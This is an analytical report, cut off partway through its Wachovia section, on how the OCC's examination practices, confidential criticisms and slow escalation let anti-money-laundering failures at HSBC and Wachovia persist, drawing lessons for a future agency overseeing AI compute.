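# Why US regulators let major bank money-laundering failures persist, and what a compute oversight agency could learn

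## How does the United States check that banks guard against money laundering?

Money laundering is making criminal proceeds look like lawful income. A drug trafficker with a lot of cash has to get it into the financial system, move it around until its origin is hard to trace, and then spend or invest it, and the easiest way to do this is usually through a bank. The United States therefore makes banks do much of the policing. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law amended many times since, banks must keep records, report large cash transactions, and send the Treasury a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. They must also run an anti-money-laundering (AML) program, the standing set of controls that this recordkeeping and reporting depend on, and government examiners check that program.

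Several large banks nonetheless ran defective programs for years with examiners on the premises. That record interests people designing oversight of compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centers) that trains and runs AI models. An agency overseeing large computing operators would likewise have to judge private firms' controls over activity it could not watch directly, and it would depend heavily on what those firms showed it.

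### What the law asks of a bank

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) is meant to keep banks from acting as intermediaries for criminal money and to leave investigators a paper trail, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The second purpose explains much about banks' incentives. A bank that never screens a payment, and so never files a report on it, may lose no money, but investigators go without information they could have used.

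At the time of the HSBC case, an AML program had to have four parts, called pillars. A bank needed internal controls, which cover its written rules, its checks on who its customers are and the software that screens payments for suspicious patterns. It also had to name a compliance officer, train its staff and arrange independent testing of the whole program, usually by its internal auditors or an outside firm. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the BSA, later added customer due diligence as a fifth pillar. The bank regulators, rather than FinCEN, examine most banks' programs because the Treasury delegated that work to them in 1994.

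Examiners do not watch a bank's payments go by. They judge whether the bank has a reasonable system for watching them.

### One examination from start to finish

During the years of HSBC's money-laundering failures, the main supervisor of large national banks was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters them. The OCC kept a team at each large bank all year under an examiner-in-charge. Outsiders know the team's routine mostly because a Senate subcommittee investigating HSBC obtained the OCC's internal papers and published a long account in 2012.

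Each year, the examiner-in-charge plans which parts of the bank the team will examine and when. For example, AML examinations might cover wire transfers in the spring and private banking in the fall. Examiners draw up a risk profile of the bank and spend their time where they think noncompliance is most likely, rather than examining everything. GAO calls this approach risk-focused. When GAO wrote, the examination cycle at a large bank ran to 36 months, so a business line that appeared low-risk could presumably go a long time without being examined closely.

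About 30 days before an examination, the examiners send the bank a letter requesting documents such as policies, audit reports and figures on alerts. The bank then knows roughly what they will review, and they first learn about its program from material the bank has put together.

Examiners then interview staff and read customer files. They also test transactions by pulling a sample of real ones and checking whether the bank's controls handled them properly. The amount of testing and the records examiners kept of it varied widely before 2005. In June 2005 the federal regulators issued a joint manual that required some testing in every examination, even when the bank appeared low-risk.

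The examiners then record what they found, and how serious they think it is, in an internal conclusion memorandum that the bank does not see. The examiner-in-charge signs a supervisory letter to the bank's management with the findings and the corrections the OCC expects. The letter need not match the memorandum, and if it leaves out a criticism, the bank is not told to correct the problem. Once a year the OCC also sends the board of directors a report of examination, which summarizes the year's work and gives the bank its ratings.

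Examiners later return to see whether the repairs worked, and here too they rely on the bank. The OCC's current enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), requires them to "substantially rely" on the bank's internal audit if they have rated it satisfactory. This saves work, but internal audit often also does the independent testing. If it is weak and the examiners have missed that, the same mistake can undermine both the original check and the check on the repair.

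### The ladder of responses

An examiner who finds something wrong can respond in several ways, from a suggestion to an order with a federal court behind it.

| Response | Public? | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | No | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | No | No |
| Cited violation of law | No | Not by itself, though it can justify an order |
| Informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding | No | No |
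| Formal agreement | Yes | No, though a breach can justify a fine |
| Cease and desist order (a consent order if the bank agrees to it) | Yes | Yes |
| Civil money penalty | Yes | Yes |

An MRA is a written criticism that the bank must correct, but it is backed only by the threat of stronger action. The same is true of a memorandum of understanding, which the OCC drafts and which looks much like a formal order but is not legally binding. A cease and desist order is binding. The OCC can enforce it in federal district court, and a willful violation is grounds for putting the bank into receivership. If the board will not sign a consent order, the OCC must file a notice of charges and go through a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the bank can appeal the result. This is a lot of work for the agency, which gives both sides a reason to settle for less.

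OCC policy is also to escalate gradually. Its manual tells staff to give banks a chance to fix problems before each step up, and to use "the least degree of OCC intervention that is reasonably necessary". The manual allows any legally supportable action at any time, and it calls for faster escalation against large banks, with a target of 180 days from the start of the relevant examination work to a proposed action. It dates from August 2026, but the preference for quiet correction is older. Twenty years earlier, regulatory officials told GAO that they resolved most BSA problems within the examination process, by getting a commitment from management or through an informal letter.

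The milder supervisory measures have recently become harder to use. Under a rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) published in the Federal Register (2026), in force since November 2, 2026, examiners need one of two grounds for an MRA. One is an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. The other is a violation of banking law. The OCC's examiner manual, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), limits the second ground to "substantive" violations, such as those that are systemic or have more than a minimal effect on customers. Lesser violations go into an appendix to the supervisory letter, and examiners may not track whether the bank has corrected them. Examiners can still make recommendations, now called "supervisory observations", but must state clearly that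 the bank need not act on them. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026) proposes writing a distinction between substantive and technical violations into regulation. The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

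It is unclear how much this changes for AML. A program that fails across the board ought to count as a systemic violation, so examiners can still issue an MRA for it, or go further. Early signs of trouble, such as a growing backlog of alerts or an overstretched compliance officer, may be harder to act on. These are problems of process, and the agencies now want examiners to put material financial risk ahead of process. Some commenters on the rule objected that weak policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial risk. The agencies replied that this did not fit their supervisory experience. They may be right about financial risk, but most of the harm from money laundering falls outside the bank, so the question remains largely open for AML.

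### The duty to issue an order

Congress took away regulators' discretion in one part of AML enforcement, at least on paper. Under section 1818(s) of title 12 of the US Code, which dates from 1986, a regulator "shall" issue a cease and desist order if a bank has failed to establish and maintain an adequate AML program, or has failed to correct a problem with the program that the regulator had already reported to it.

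The regulator still has to decide that one of these things has happened. In a joint statement on how they apply the section, archived by the FDIC, the agencies commit to issuing an order in such cases after carefully reviewing the facts and circumstances. They also distinguish problems that a bank must correct, which examiners report in writing to the board or senior management, from "suggestions for improvement", which examiners may pass on by other means. A bank can ignore a suggestion without triggering the agencies' duty to issue an order. The ABA Banking Journal (2020) reported that an August 2020 update kept the same triggers and let the agencies decide how to respond to other BSA deficiencies.

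Whether a regulator must issue an order therefore depends on how examiners classify a problem. If they conclude that the bank lacks an adequate program, the regulator must issue one. If they describe a weakness in one of the controls and issue an MRA, the regulator doesn't have to issue an order unless the bank fails to fix the weakness. GAO reviewed 138 examinations and found that examiners used "violation", "apparent violation", "weakness", "deficiency" and "exception" for what looked like similar problems. Examiners also generally did not agree on when a deficiency in a BSA program amounted to a violation. This leaves regulators a lot of discretion, even though the duty to issue an order is mandatory. The OCC's current manual also provides a non-public alternative, a notice of deficiency, for BSA problems that do not meet the statutory test.

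### Ratings and what they cost a bank

Examiners can also put pressure on a bank through its CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank a composite score on the same scale. A poor score raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can restrict what it owns. A national bank generally counts as "well managed" only if its composite and management ratings are 1 or 2. If it loses that status while it holds a financial subsidiary, it must sign an agreement with the OCC. If it has not fixed the problem within 180 days, the OCC may make it give up control of the subsidiary.

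AML findings affect a bank's rating mainly through the management score. The federal regulators' joint council, which maintains the rating system, explained in a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) that findings from specialty reviews, including AML reviews, often feed into the management rating. An analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that management had influenced the composite rating more than any other component. In principle, then, a bad AML program could lower the rating of even a highly profitable bank.

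The council proposed in the same notice to weaken that link. Its draft would remove the "special consideration" that examiners now give to management in the composite. It would generally reserve management ratings of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk, although significant noncompliance with the law could still justify one. It would also drop a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors from the factors examiners weigh when they rate management. That last change looks like the most important one for AML, because a bank can leave the same warning unaddressed for years before its finances suffer. The council took comments until August 17, 2026.

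### Who gets to know

Almost everything short of a formal agreement is confidential, including supervisory letters, MRAs, reports of examination and ratings. The OCC also forbids banks to disclose an informal action, or even a proposed consent order that nobody has signed, unless its disclosure rules allow it. Banks generally cannot contest a rating in public, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out. The OCC did not publish its manual on MRAs until August 2026, according to the bulletin that released it (OCC, 2026). In February 2026, the head of the OCC wrote to bank chief executives that he was reviewing all outstanding MRAs that had not yet led to enforcement. The public learned of the review because a reporter obtained the letter and Bloomberg Law published *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

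Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that banks are more candid with examiners who keep confidences, and that news of a bad rating could start a run on deposits. The worry about runs probably applies more to loan losses than to AML failures. To learn what examiners saw, and when, outsiders mostly have to wait for a Senate inquiry, an inspector general's review (an audit by an agency's independent internal watchdog) or a criminal case. In some of the criminal cases GAO reviewed, law enforcement investigations found the BSA failures before examiners did.

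This skews the public evidence toward failures. Outsiders can study only the cases that went badly enough to attract prosecutors or senators, because a bank that got an MRA and quietly fixed its program leaves no public trace. Nobody outside the agencies can work out how often private pressure succeeds, but the public cases do show in detail how it fails.

Most of the evidence comes from four of these cases. The OCC was the main federal bank supervisor in all four, so they are better evidence about one agency's habits than about American bank supervision in general. The dates of failure come from the banks' settlements with prosecutors, except for Riggs, where they come from a Senate inquiry. Prosecutors' dates can start later than the examiners' first criticisms, as at HSBC.

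| Bank | Years of failure | Main regulator | Year of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs | 1997–2004 | OCC | 2005 |
| Wachovia | 2004–2007 | OCC | 2010 |
| HSBC Bank USA | 2006–2010 | OCC | 2012 |
| TD Bank | 2014–2023 | OCC | 2024 |

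## Why did the OCC take six years to act against HSBC?

HSBC Bank USA is the American arm of HSBC, a banking group based in London. Much of its business in the 2000s was moving dollars for other banks. A bank in Mexico City or Tokyo generally needs a correspondent account in the United States to make dollar payments for its customers. A correspondent account is one that a bank holds for another financial firm so that the firm's customers can move money through it. HSBC Bank USA provided these accounts to outside banks and to HSBC's own affiliates abroad. It therefore handled money for many people it had never met, and it relied on other banks to check who they were.

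The OCC became the bank's main supervisor in July 2004 and issued its first order against it in October 2010. Most of what outsiders know about the years between comes from *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing* (2012), a report by the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations for a hearing in July 2012. The OCC mostly didn't dispute the staff's account, even though they had set out to explain a failure. Thomas Curry, who had become Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the OCC, about three months before the hearing, accepted the concerns behind all the recommendations addressed to his agency. In *Statement of Thomas J. Curry* (2012), he conceded that the OCC "could have, and should have taken this action sooner".

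### The agreement the OCC inherited

HSBC was already in trouble over money laundering when the OCC became its regulator. Fox Business' *Regulator Let HSBC Woes 'Fester'* recounts that in 2003, when the bank held a New York State charter, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the state's banking regulators ordered it to fix its AML controls, and it signed a written agreement to do so. In July 2004 HSBC switched to a national charter, which made the OCC responsible for ensuring that it kept the agreement.

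The OCC ended the agreement in February 2006 because it had decided that the bank had met the terms, even though OCC examiners had by then issued at least 30 MRAs about the bank's AML controls. A bank can write all the policies and install all the software it promised and still run a program that works badly. The OCC may have been checking the bank against the text of the agreement. In that case, it could have concluded in good faith that the bank had complied, while its examiners kept finding faults.

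When the OCC ended the agreement in February 2006, it gave up the chance to fine HSBC for a breach. That left it with only Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs), a weaker response, even though its examiners' criticisms of the bank were increasing.

### Two recommendations that went nowhere

Between January 2005 and July 2009, the OCC carried out 43 AML examinations at HSBC, about one every five or six weeks, and issued 83 MRAs. The OCC was paying attention to the bank, but in that period it took no enforcement action over the bank's AML program, not even an informal one.

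Examiners twice wanted to go further. In 2007 they examined the bank's pouch services. A foreign bank collects paper instruments, such as traveler's checks and money orders, and sends them in a pouch to a US bank, which turns them into dollars in the foreign bank's account. Criminals like these instruments because they can buy them with cash and the paper reveals little about who is behind the money. The examiners found problems serious enough that they wanted a cease and desist order, which the OCC considered but did not issue.

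In one case that the subcommittee's staff traced, HSBC Bank USA cleared more than $290 million in traveler's checks in less than four years for Hokuriku, a regional bank in Japan. Many of the checks arrived in large blocks with consecutive numbers and the same illegible signature. The checks benefited Russians who said they were in the used-car trade. HSBC stopped clearing them only in October 2008, the year after the pouch examination. An order in 2007 might well have made it stop sooner.

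In 2008 examiners turned to embassy banking, which means holding accounts for foreign embassies and their staff. These accounts are risky because the officials who control them may be able to divert public money, and because a bank may hesitate to question a government. The OCC knew this risk well from the scandal at Riggs, another bank it supervised, which had centered on embassy accounts only four years earlier. Examiners again wanted an order but did not get one.

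In 2008, the OCC also received a tip about HSBC's AML work from former employees, a source independent of the bank's management. The tip did not lead to an order either.

The OCC seems to have examined HSBC more often after 2007. Fox Business reported that the agency had completed 21 examinations by the end of that year. If this count and the total of 43 cover the same kind of examination, the OCC did 22 more in the next 19 months, about twice as many a month as before. It was responding to bad findings by examining more, which is natural for an agency full of examiners and produces visible work. But a bank that has learned to live with MRAs has little to fear from more of them.

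### What changed in 2009

The OCC changed course after hearing from criminal investigators. In 2009, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement approached it about a money-laundering investigation involving HSBC accounts. The OCC also learned that federal prosecutors in West Virginia were investigating money laundering through the bank. The OCC then widened an ongoing examination into a full review of the bank's AML program.

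The OCC set out the results in a long supervisory letter in September 2010. They were far worse than the earlier MRAs would have led anyone to expect:

- The bank had a backlog of more than 17,000 alerts, warnings from its own monitoring system about possibly suspicious activity, that nobody had reviewed.
- It was not monitoring about $60 trillion a year in wire transfers, because the customers were in countries that it rated as lower risk.
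- From mid-2006 to mid-2009 it did not monitor the bulk cash that it bought from HSBC's foreign affiliates, which came to about $15 billion.
- It had opened correspondent accounts for those affiliates without first checking how risky they were.

In 2009 the bank handled 30.2 million wire transfers worth about $94.5 trillion. (The Senate report in one place gives the number of wires as 30.2 trillion, which must be a misprint because the average wire would have been worth about three dollars.) If $60 trillion went unmonitored, the bank was screening at most little more than a third of its wires by value. Mexico was among the countries in the bank's lowest risk category until 2009, which exempted money from there from the usual scrutiny. That money deserved the closest scrutiny, because HSBC's Mexican affiliate shipped $7 billion in cash to the United States in 2007 and 2008, more than any other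 Mexican bank or HSBC affiliate.

HSBC's board agreed to a cease and desist order dated October 6, 2010. The OCC (2010) cited deficiencies in the bank's overall AML program and in its payments, banknotes and foreign correspondent businesses. The Federal Reserve, which still oversaw the bank's holding company, issued a parallel order on managing compliance risk across the whole US group (Federal Reserve Board, *Cease and desist order against HSBC North America Holdings*, 2010).

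The OCC's examiners had reported problems for about five years without producing an order. Contact from investigators then prompted the agency to act, and an order came the following year. The full review found much worse problems than anyone had documented before, but this is a weak defense of the delay, because the OCC could legally have carried out that review at any time and 83 MRAs were a good reason to do it sooner.

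### How 83 criticisms failed to add up

The subcommittee's staff identified five weaknesses in how the OCC supervised AML programs, from how it planned examinations to how it rated banks. At HSBC, these weaknesses made each other worse.

The OCC examined HSBC's AML controls one business at a time, writing up the problems in each before moving on to another. This approach suits a bank whose problems are confined to individual businesses, but HSBC's worst problems were in things its businesses shared, such as the country risk ratings that determined which wires the bank monitored and the number of people available to review alerts. An examiner looking at the embassy business would see these only as problems with that business.

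HSBC's repairs were equally narrow. The bank promised to correct each problem examiners found, and sometimes did, but only where they had found it. This mattered because an uncorrected problem is one of the triggers for a mandatory order under section 1818(s). If examiners describe a weakness as a pouch services problem and the bank fixes it there, a similar weakness in embassy banking looks new rather than uncorrected. Whether or not anyone at the OCC reasoned this way, a bank could keep receiving MRAs for years without clearly triggering the OCC's duty to issue an order.

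Examiners at other agencies had a way to signal something between a local weakness and a failed program. They could cite the bank for violating one of the four program pillars, such as internal controls. The OCC rarely allowed this. The Senate report gives the number of examinations and pillar citations at each agency, from which one can work out the rates:

| Agency | AML examinations | Pillar violations cited | Citations per 1,000 examinations |
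|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | about 6,600 | 16 | 2.4 |
| Federal Reserve | about 4,800 | 159 | 33 |
| FDIC | about 12,800 | 714 | 56 |

The Federal Reserve cited pillar violations about 14 times as often as the OCC, and the FDIC about 23 times as often. The gap came mainly from policy, though differences between the banks could explain some of it. The FDIC supervises many small banks, which may be more likely to have skipped their independent test or never trained their tellers. But it is unlikely that national banks were 14 times better at meeting the same four requirements, and the OCC never argued that they were.

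Curry told the senators that the policy was meant to focus staff on whether a bank's deficiencies added up to a violation of the whole program requirement, because such a violation makes an order mandatory. The policy had some merit, since citing a single pillar gives examiners an easy way to sound severe without issuing an order. But it left them with no step between writing another MRA, which committed the OCC to nothing, and declaring that the entire program had failed, which committed it to a public order and possibly a legal fight. At HSBC, examiners had ample evidence of poor internal controls for years, but the OCC cited no violation of that pillar.

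Even when examiners found problems, some of the OCC's supervisory letters to HSBC toned down the criticisms in the examiners' internal memoranda or asked for weaker reforms than the examiners had recommended. The examiners thought their pouch and embassy findings warranted an order, but the OCC only told the bank to address them. A bank executive reading only the letters could reasonably have concluded that the OCC was dissatisfied but not alarmed. Softened letters also mislead the agency, because new examiners who rely on them will underestimate the problems that earlier examiners found.

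The criticisms also had little effect on the bank's ratings. Other federal regulators counted AML problems against the management component of CAMELS, but the OCC treated AML as part of consumer compliance, which is rated separately. The consumer compliance rating mostly concerns whether a bank treats its customers lawfully, for instance in lending and disclosure. AML fits poorly there because the victims of money laundering are rarely the bank's customers. As a result, HSBC's 83 MRAs mainly affected a rating that its executives had less reason to worry about.

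The OCC still had its enforcement tools but did not use them. The other weaknesses help explain this one, though I would not say they excuse it.

The OCC could have asked HSBC for a memorandum of understanding at any point after February 2006, without publicity and without proving that the whole program had failed. Its own staff specifically recommended an order in 2007 and again in 2008. Piecemeal examinations can explain why the OCC missed the $60 trillion in unmonitored wires, but not why it decided against stronger action on the pouch business, where examiners had seen the problem and proposed a remedy.

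### Two examiners and 32 businesses

The OCC had two full-time anti-money-laundering examiners at HSBC. Reviewing one of the bank's 32 business units took 8 to 10 weeks, and reviewing all of them took about three years.

Reviewing every unit once would take 256 to 320 weeks of work if each review occupied one examiner. Two examiners have 312 weeks between them in three years, before holidays, training and sick leave. They could therefore just about review every unit in three years, with almost no time left to follow up on old MRAs or study anything that cut across the units. If each review occupied both examiners, reviewing every unit would take five to six years.

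The first assumption fits the number of examinations better. With one examiner each, 43 examinations of 8 to 10 weeks would take 344 to 430 weeks of examiner time, and two examiners had a combined total of about 476 weeks from January 2005 to July 2009. With two examiners each, the OCC could not have done 43 examinations of that length without bringing in people from elsewhere, which it may sometimes have done.

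Either way, a unit that passed its review could expect to wait about three years for the next one. This workload may also explain why the OCC kept examining the bank one unit at a time. Two people fully booked with unit reviews can't easily stop to check whether the bank's monitoring system covers most of its wire transfers, and nobody would have blamed them for sticking to the plan.

Staffing does not fully explain the delay, though. Issuing an order depends more on lawyers and managers than on examiners, and in 2007 and 2008 the examiners had already done their work.

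### The OCC's side

The OCC had a substantial enforcement record elsewhere. From 2005 to 2011 it issued 43 AML orders and accounted for 62% of federal AML penalties. This record does less to explain the delay at HSBC, because orders and penalties show what the OCC did after deciding that a program had failed, and at HSBC the delay came before that decision.

The figures also fit the idea that the OCC had too few measures between an MRA and an order. It issued 43 orders over those years, while the Senate report's count of its pillar citations is only 16. If timidity were the only problem, the OCC would probably have issued few of either.

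The OCC's other explanation was the financial crisis. Large banks were in danger of collapse, and supervisors had good reason to put loan losses and funding ahead of traveler's checks. This is plausible for 2008, when examiners recommended an order over embassy banking, because the managers who would have had to approve it were also responsible for the bank's solvency. But the OCC ended the 2003 agreement in February 2006, well before the crisis, and the pouch examination took place in 2007, before its worst phase. AML examinations also continued throughout. The OCC was already slow to act before the crisis, which may have delayed it further.

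Curry added that AML is inherently difficult because banks must pick out suspicious payments from an enormous volume while criminals keep changing their methods. He is right about detecting laundering, but that difficulty has less to do with reading a backlog of alerts or noticing that a bank has exempted its own affiliates from monitoring.

### Would an earlier order have worked?

The case against the OCC depends on whether an earlier order would have made HSBC repair its program, and the evidence from after 2010 is mixed. The cease and desist order that HSBC signed that year evidently wasn't enough by itself, because in December 2012 the OCC (2012) fined the bank $500 million, partly for failing to comply fully with it.

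HSBC did start to spend money, however. Its US bank went from 92 full-time AML staff in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012, according to its settlement with the Justice Department. Some of this increase was due to the concurrent criminal investigation, which could have cost the bank far more than the OCC could. We can't separate the investigation's effect from that of the OCC's action, but nothing comparable had happened in the years when HSBC was receiving only MRAs.

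An earlier order might also have missed the larger problems. The examiners in 2007 were concerned with pouch services, and an order confined to that business might have ended the Hokuriku checks without addressing the Mexican cash. To catch those larger problems, the OCC would have needed the full review as well as the order, and both would have had to come before mid-2006 to prevent the whole three-year gap in monitoring cash from affiliates.

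The delay mostly harmed people outside the bank. The Justice Department found that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through HSBC. In the December 2012 settlement, the bank admitted that it had failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the bank complied with the settlement's terms for five years.

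### What Curry promised to change

At the hearing Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, called the OCC's record at HSBC "pretty feeble enforcement", according to American Banker's *Comptroller Curry Vows Tougher Enforcement, Higher Ethics at OCC*. Curry replied that he wanted the OCC to be much more aggressive in future. He made three commitments that closely matched the weaknesses the Senate staff had found.

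He said that examiners would presume that serious AML deficiencies lowered a bank's management rating. This was probably the most important change for a bank's incentives, because AML problems would then count against the bank before anyone issued an order. Examiners could still use their judgment to rebut the presumption. The draft 2026 rating rules would weaken the link between AML deficiencies and management ratings.

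Curry also promised to revise the work of the Large Bank BSA Review Team, an internal OCC group, so that it would react faster when a bank had several MRAs or apparent pillar violations. Such a team should notice a bank like HSBC. The team already existed in 2012, so the reform meant getting it to act on these problems. He said the agency would look into how it tracked MRAs and violations, which suggests that nobody had been reliably adding up the MRAs.

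Curry's last commitment was to let examiners cite individual pillar violations more freely and to get an overall view of a bank's AML program sooner. He warned that examiners might then cite a pillar instead of making the harder finding that the whole program had failed. The OCC would then have replaced a long run of MRAs with a long run of pillar citations. Curry told the senators that the agency would have to avoid creating that incentive, but he did not explain how.

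## How did Mexican exchange-house money pass through Wachovia unchecked?

The OCC also supervised Wachovia, one of the country's largest banks, based in Charlotte, North Carolina. While the agency's examiners were documenting problems at HSBC, Wachovia was also bringing in dollars from Mexico. Its Miami office managed correspondent accounts for casas de cambio, Mexican currency exchange houses that also send money abroad. A customer could hand cash to an exchange house in Mexico, which could then wire the same value through its Wachovia account to a seller in the United States. Many people had lawful reasons to do this, but it also suited drug traffickers, who had a lot of cash in Mexico and wanted to buy things elsewhere, including aircraft.

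The settlements Wachovia signed in March 2010 describe in detail what went wrong inside the bank but contain almost nothing about what the OCC's examiners knew.

### Wires, cash and scanned checks

Most of the money came by wire. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) reports that from May 2004 to May 2007 Wachovia processed more than 2.1 million wire transfers, worth nearly $374 billion, for 13 exchange houses. That is about $178,000 a wire and $120 billion a year. Wachovia had built up the business partly to reach Hispanic customers who send wages home, but wages can't explain these sums. The Wall Street Journal's *Wachovia Is Under Scrutiny in Latin Drug-Money Probe* (2008) gives an estimate of a little over $50 billion a year for all remittances from the United States to Latin America, and remittances flow in the opposite direction from the exchange houses' wires. Much of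 the rest was presumably payment for trade.

Some of the wires looked odd regardless of who had sent them. The Observer's *How a Big US Bank Laundered Billions from Mexico’s Murderous Drug Gangs* (2011) quotes from the facts Wachovia admitted to the Justice Department. In one case, four people sent ten round-number wires over two days to an aircraft broker's account. The senders' names were false, and the company behind the aircraft purchase was a shell. Investigators later seized the plane with about 2,000 kilograms of cocaine on board.

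Wachovia also took in large volumes of banknotes, as HSBC's US bank did from its Mexican affiliate. Many exchange houses sent at least 50% more cash a month than they had told Wachovia to expect. Employees sometimes noticed anomalies in the volume or mix of notes but did not tell the compliance staff. The business line's reviews of its cash deposits mostly covered profits and logistics. FinCEN found that from 2004 to 2008 Wachovia filed only one suspicious activity report on bulk cash from its foreign correspondent customers.

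The third channel was checks. Exchange houses had long sent paper checks and traveler's checks in pouches, and in May 2005 Wachovia introduced remote deposit capture, which lets a customer abroad scan a check and deposit the image. Nobody wrote the code needed to include these deposits in the bank's supplemental check monitoring. Over two years, about six million scanned checks went through without adequate monitoring. Wachovia discovered the gap in November 2007 while looking into more than $1 billion in consecutively numbered checks from one customer of one foreign correspondent.

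The agencies published different totals for cash and checks, mostly because they counted different customers:

| Channel | Amount | Whose money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires | $373.6 billion | Exchange houses | Justice Department |
| Bulk cash | $4.7 billion | Exchange houses | Justice Department |
| Bulk cash | about $10 billion | Customers in Mexico | FinCEN |
| Bulk cash | nearly $14 billion | Exchange houses and other foreign correspondents | OCC |
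| Scanned checks | nearly $47 billion | All foreign correspondents | FinCEN |
| Scanned checks | about $41 billion | Exchange houses and other foreign correspondents | OCC |

The OCC's figures come from the OCC's *Consent Order* (2010). Neither agency explained why their totals for scanned checks differ by some $6 billion.

### A monitoring system sized to its staff

Wachovia's software for detecting suspicious wires monitored each foreign correspondent as a whole and was not designed to pick out individual payments. Each alert covered 1,400 transactions on average and as many as 30,000, which made it nearly useless to the person reviewing it.

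The bank also capped alerts at the number its staff could handle. The unit that monitored foreign correspondents started in 2005 with as few as three people, and the bank kept adjusting the software so that it produced about 300 alerts a month on these customers. Wachovia handled more than six million wires a month for these customers, so 300 alerts of average size would have covered about 7% of the wires, even if reviewers had read every transaction in every alert. When the bank removed the caps in April 2009, the monthly number of alerts began to vary and sometimes exceeded 500.

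A constant number of alerts is a warning sign, because the amount of suspicious activity varies over time. An examiner who asked for a year of monthly alert totals could have noticed the pattern.

Wachovia also knew too little about its customers. Some exchange houses had smaller exchange houses and money remitters as customers, whose payments also passed through the Wachovia accounts. The bank was in effect serving firms it had never vetted, although its own files contained evidence of them. It rated some foreign money transmitters "high risk" or "very high risk" but did not monitor them more closely. It also had a backlog of more than 6,700 subpoenas that it had not promptly checked for signs that it should report a customer.

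Independent testing should have caught some of this. FinCEN found that Wachovia's internal auditors had not adequately tested bulk cash, pouches or scanned checks. Internal and external auditors did criticize the foreign correspondent business, but management repeatedly failed to act and internal audit did not follow up. Examiners had the power to read these audit findings in the bank's files, but it is unknown whether they did.

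### The difference between $420 billion and $110 million

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced that Wachovia had failed to monitor effectively "more than $420 billion" in transactions with the exchange houses, as quoted in Global Ganja Report's *Wachovia to pay $160 million in money laundering case*. This is the best-known number in the case, and it evidently comes from adding the Justice Department's figures for wires and cash to FinCEN's figure for scanned checks, which gives about $425 billion. The DEA's description is a little inaccurate, because FinCEN's figure for checks includes foreign customers that were not exchange houses.

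Wachovia did not properly monitor $420 billion, most of which may have been lawful. Investigators traced at least $110 million in drug proceeds through the exchange-house accounts, or about one dollar in every 3,800. Nearly $13 million that passed through the accounts paid for aircraft that traffickers used, and authorities seized more than 20,000 kilograms of cocaine from those aircraft.

Most of the $378.4 billion in wires and cash probably wasn't criminal. The sum equaled about a third of Mexico's annual output, and exchange houses did a great deal of ordinary business. But commentators often treat the whole sum as laundered money. An article published by the Foreign Policy Association, for example, called it all "dirty money". Because the drug trade could not have produced that much, the article concluded that other crimes must have supplied the rest, but ordinary business is a simpler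 explanation.

The $110 million is a minimum, because it includes only what investigators could trace years later through accounts that nobody had monitored properly. Wachovia's own review of the 13 exchange houses led it to file more than 4,200 suspicious activity reports covering over $8 billion, about 2% of the value of the wires. Some of these payments were probably innocent. The true amount of criminal money could be well above $110 million, but nobody has established it.

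### What the bank and its examiners had been told

The Wall Street Journal reported that regulators and drug investigators had warned banks about Mexican exchange houses since the mid-1990s. Wachovia admitted in its settlement that it had understood the risk "as early as 2004". By July 2005 it also knew that other large US banks were leaving the business because of money-laundering concerns.

The most specific public warning came on April 28, 2006, in FinCEN's *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Repatriation of Currency Smuggled into Mexico* (2006). FinCEN explained that US banks had made it harder for traffickers to deposit cash, so traffickers were smuggling the cash into Mexico and sending it back through financial firms there. It listed signs to look for:

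- Exchange houses were sending large volumes of small bills to their US accounts by armored transport.
- They were ordering wires to places with which they had no apparent business connection.
- Their deposits included checks or money orders with consecutive numbers.

This covers all three channels at Wachovia. If the wires flowed at an even rate, about $130 billion went through after FinCEN issued the guidance.

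Wachovia's employees knew about FinCEN's warning and discussed it. FinCEN also emphasized that it was not telling banks to curtail business with exchange houses. Wachovia could lawfully stay in the market, but it had to watch these customers more closely, especially as other banks left. An exchange house that loses one bank has to find another, so the risk tends to collect at the banks that stay. Majapara, a Mexican exchange house, said in court papers that it had used several banks until February 2007, ten months after the warning, when it moved virtually all its business to Wachovia in return for a large line of credit.

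The OCC's examiners had the warning too. On July 19, 2006 the agency forwarded it to every national bank and to "All Examining Personnel", as the address line of the OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2006) shows. The OCC's annual report also listed AML compliance first among that year's supervisory priorities. The agency therefore knew that Mexican exchange houses were risky, so its slowness at Wachovia must have had another cause.

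### Who found the problem first?

The public evidence suggests that criminal investigators uncovered the problem. In June 2005, federal prosecutors in Miami, the DEA and the Internal Revenue Service began tracing wires from Mexico that had paid for drug-running aircraft, which led them to exchange-house accounts at Wachovia. In May 2007 they opened a second inquiry, with FinCEN, into the bank's anti-money-laundering program, according to a case summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime.

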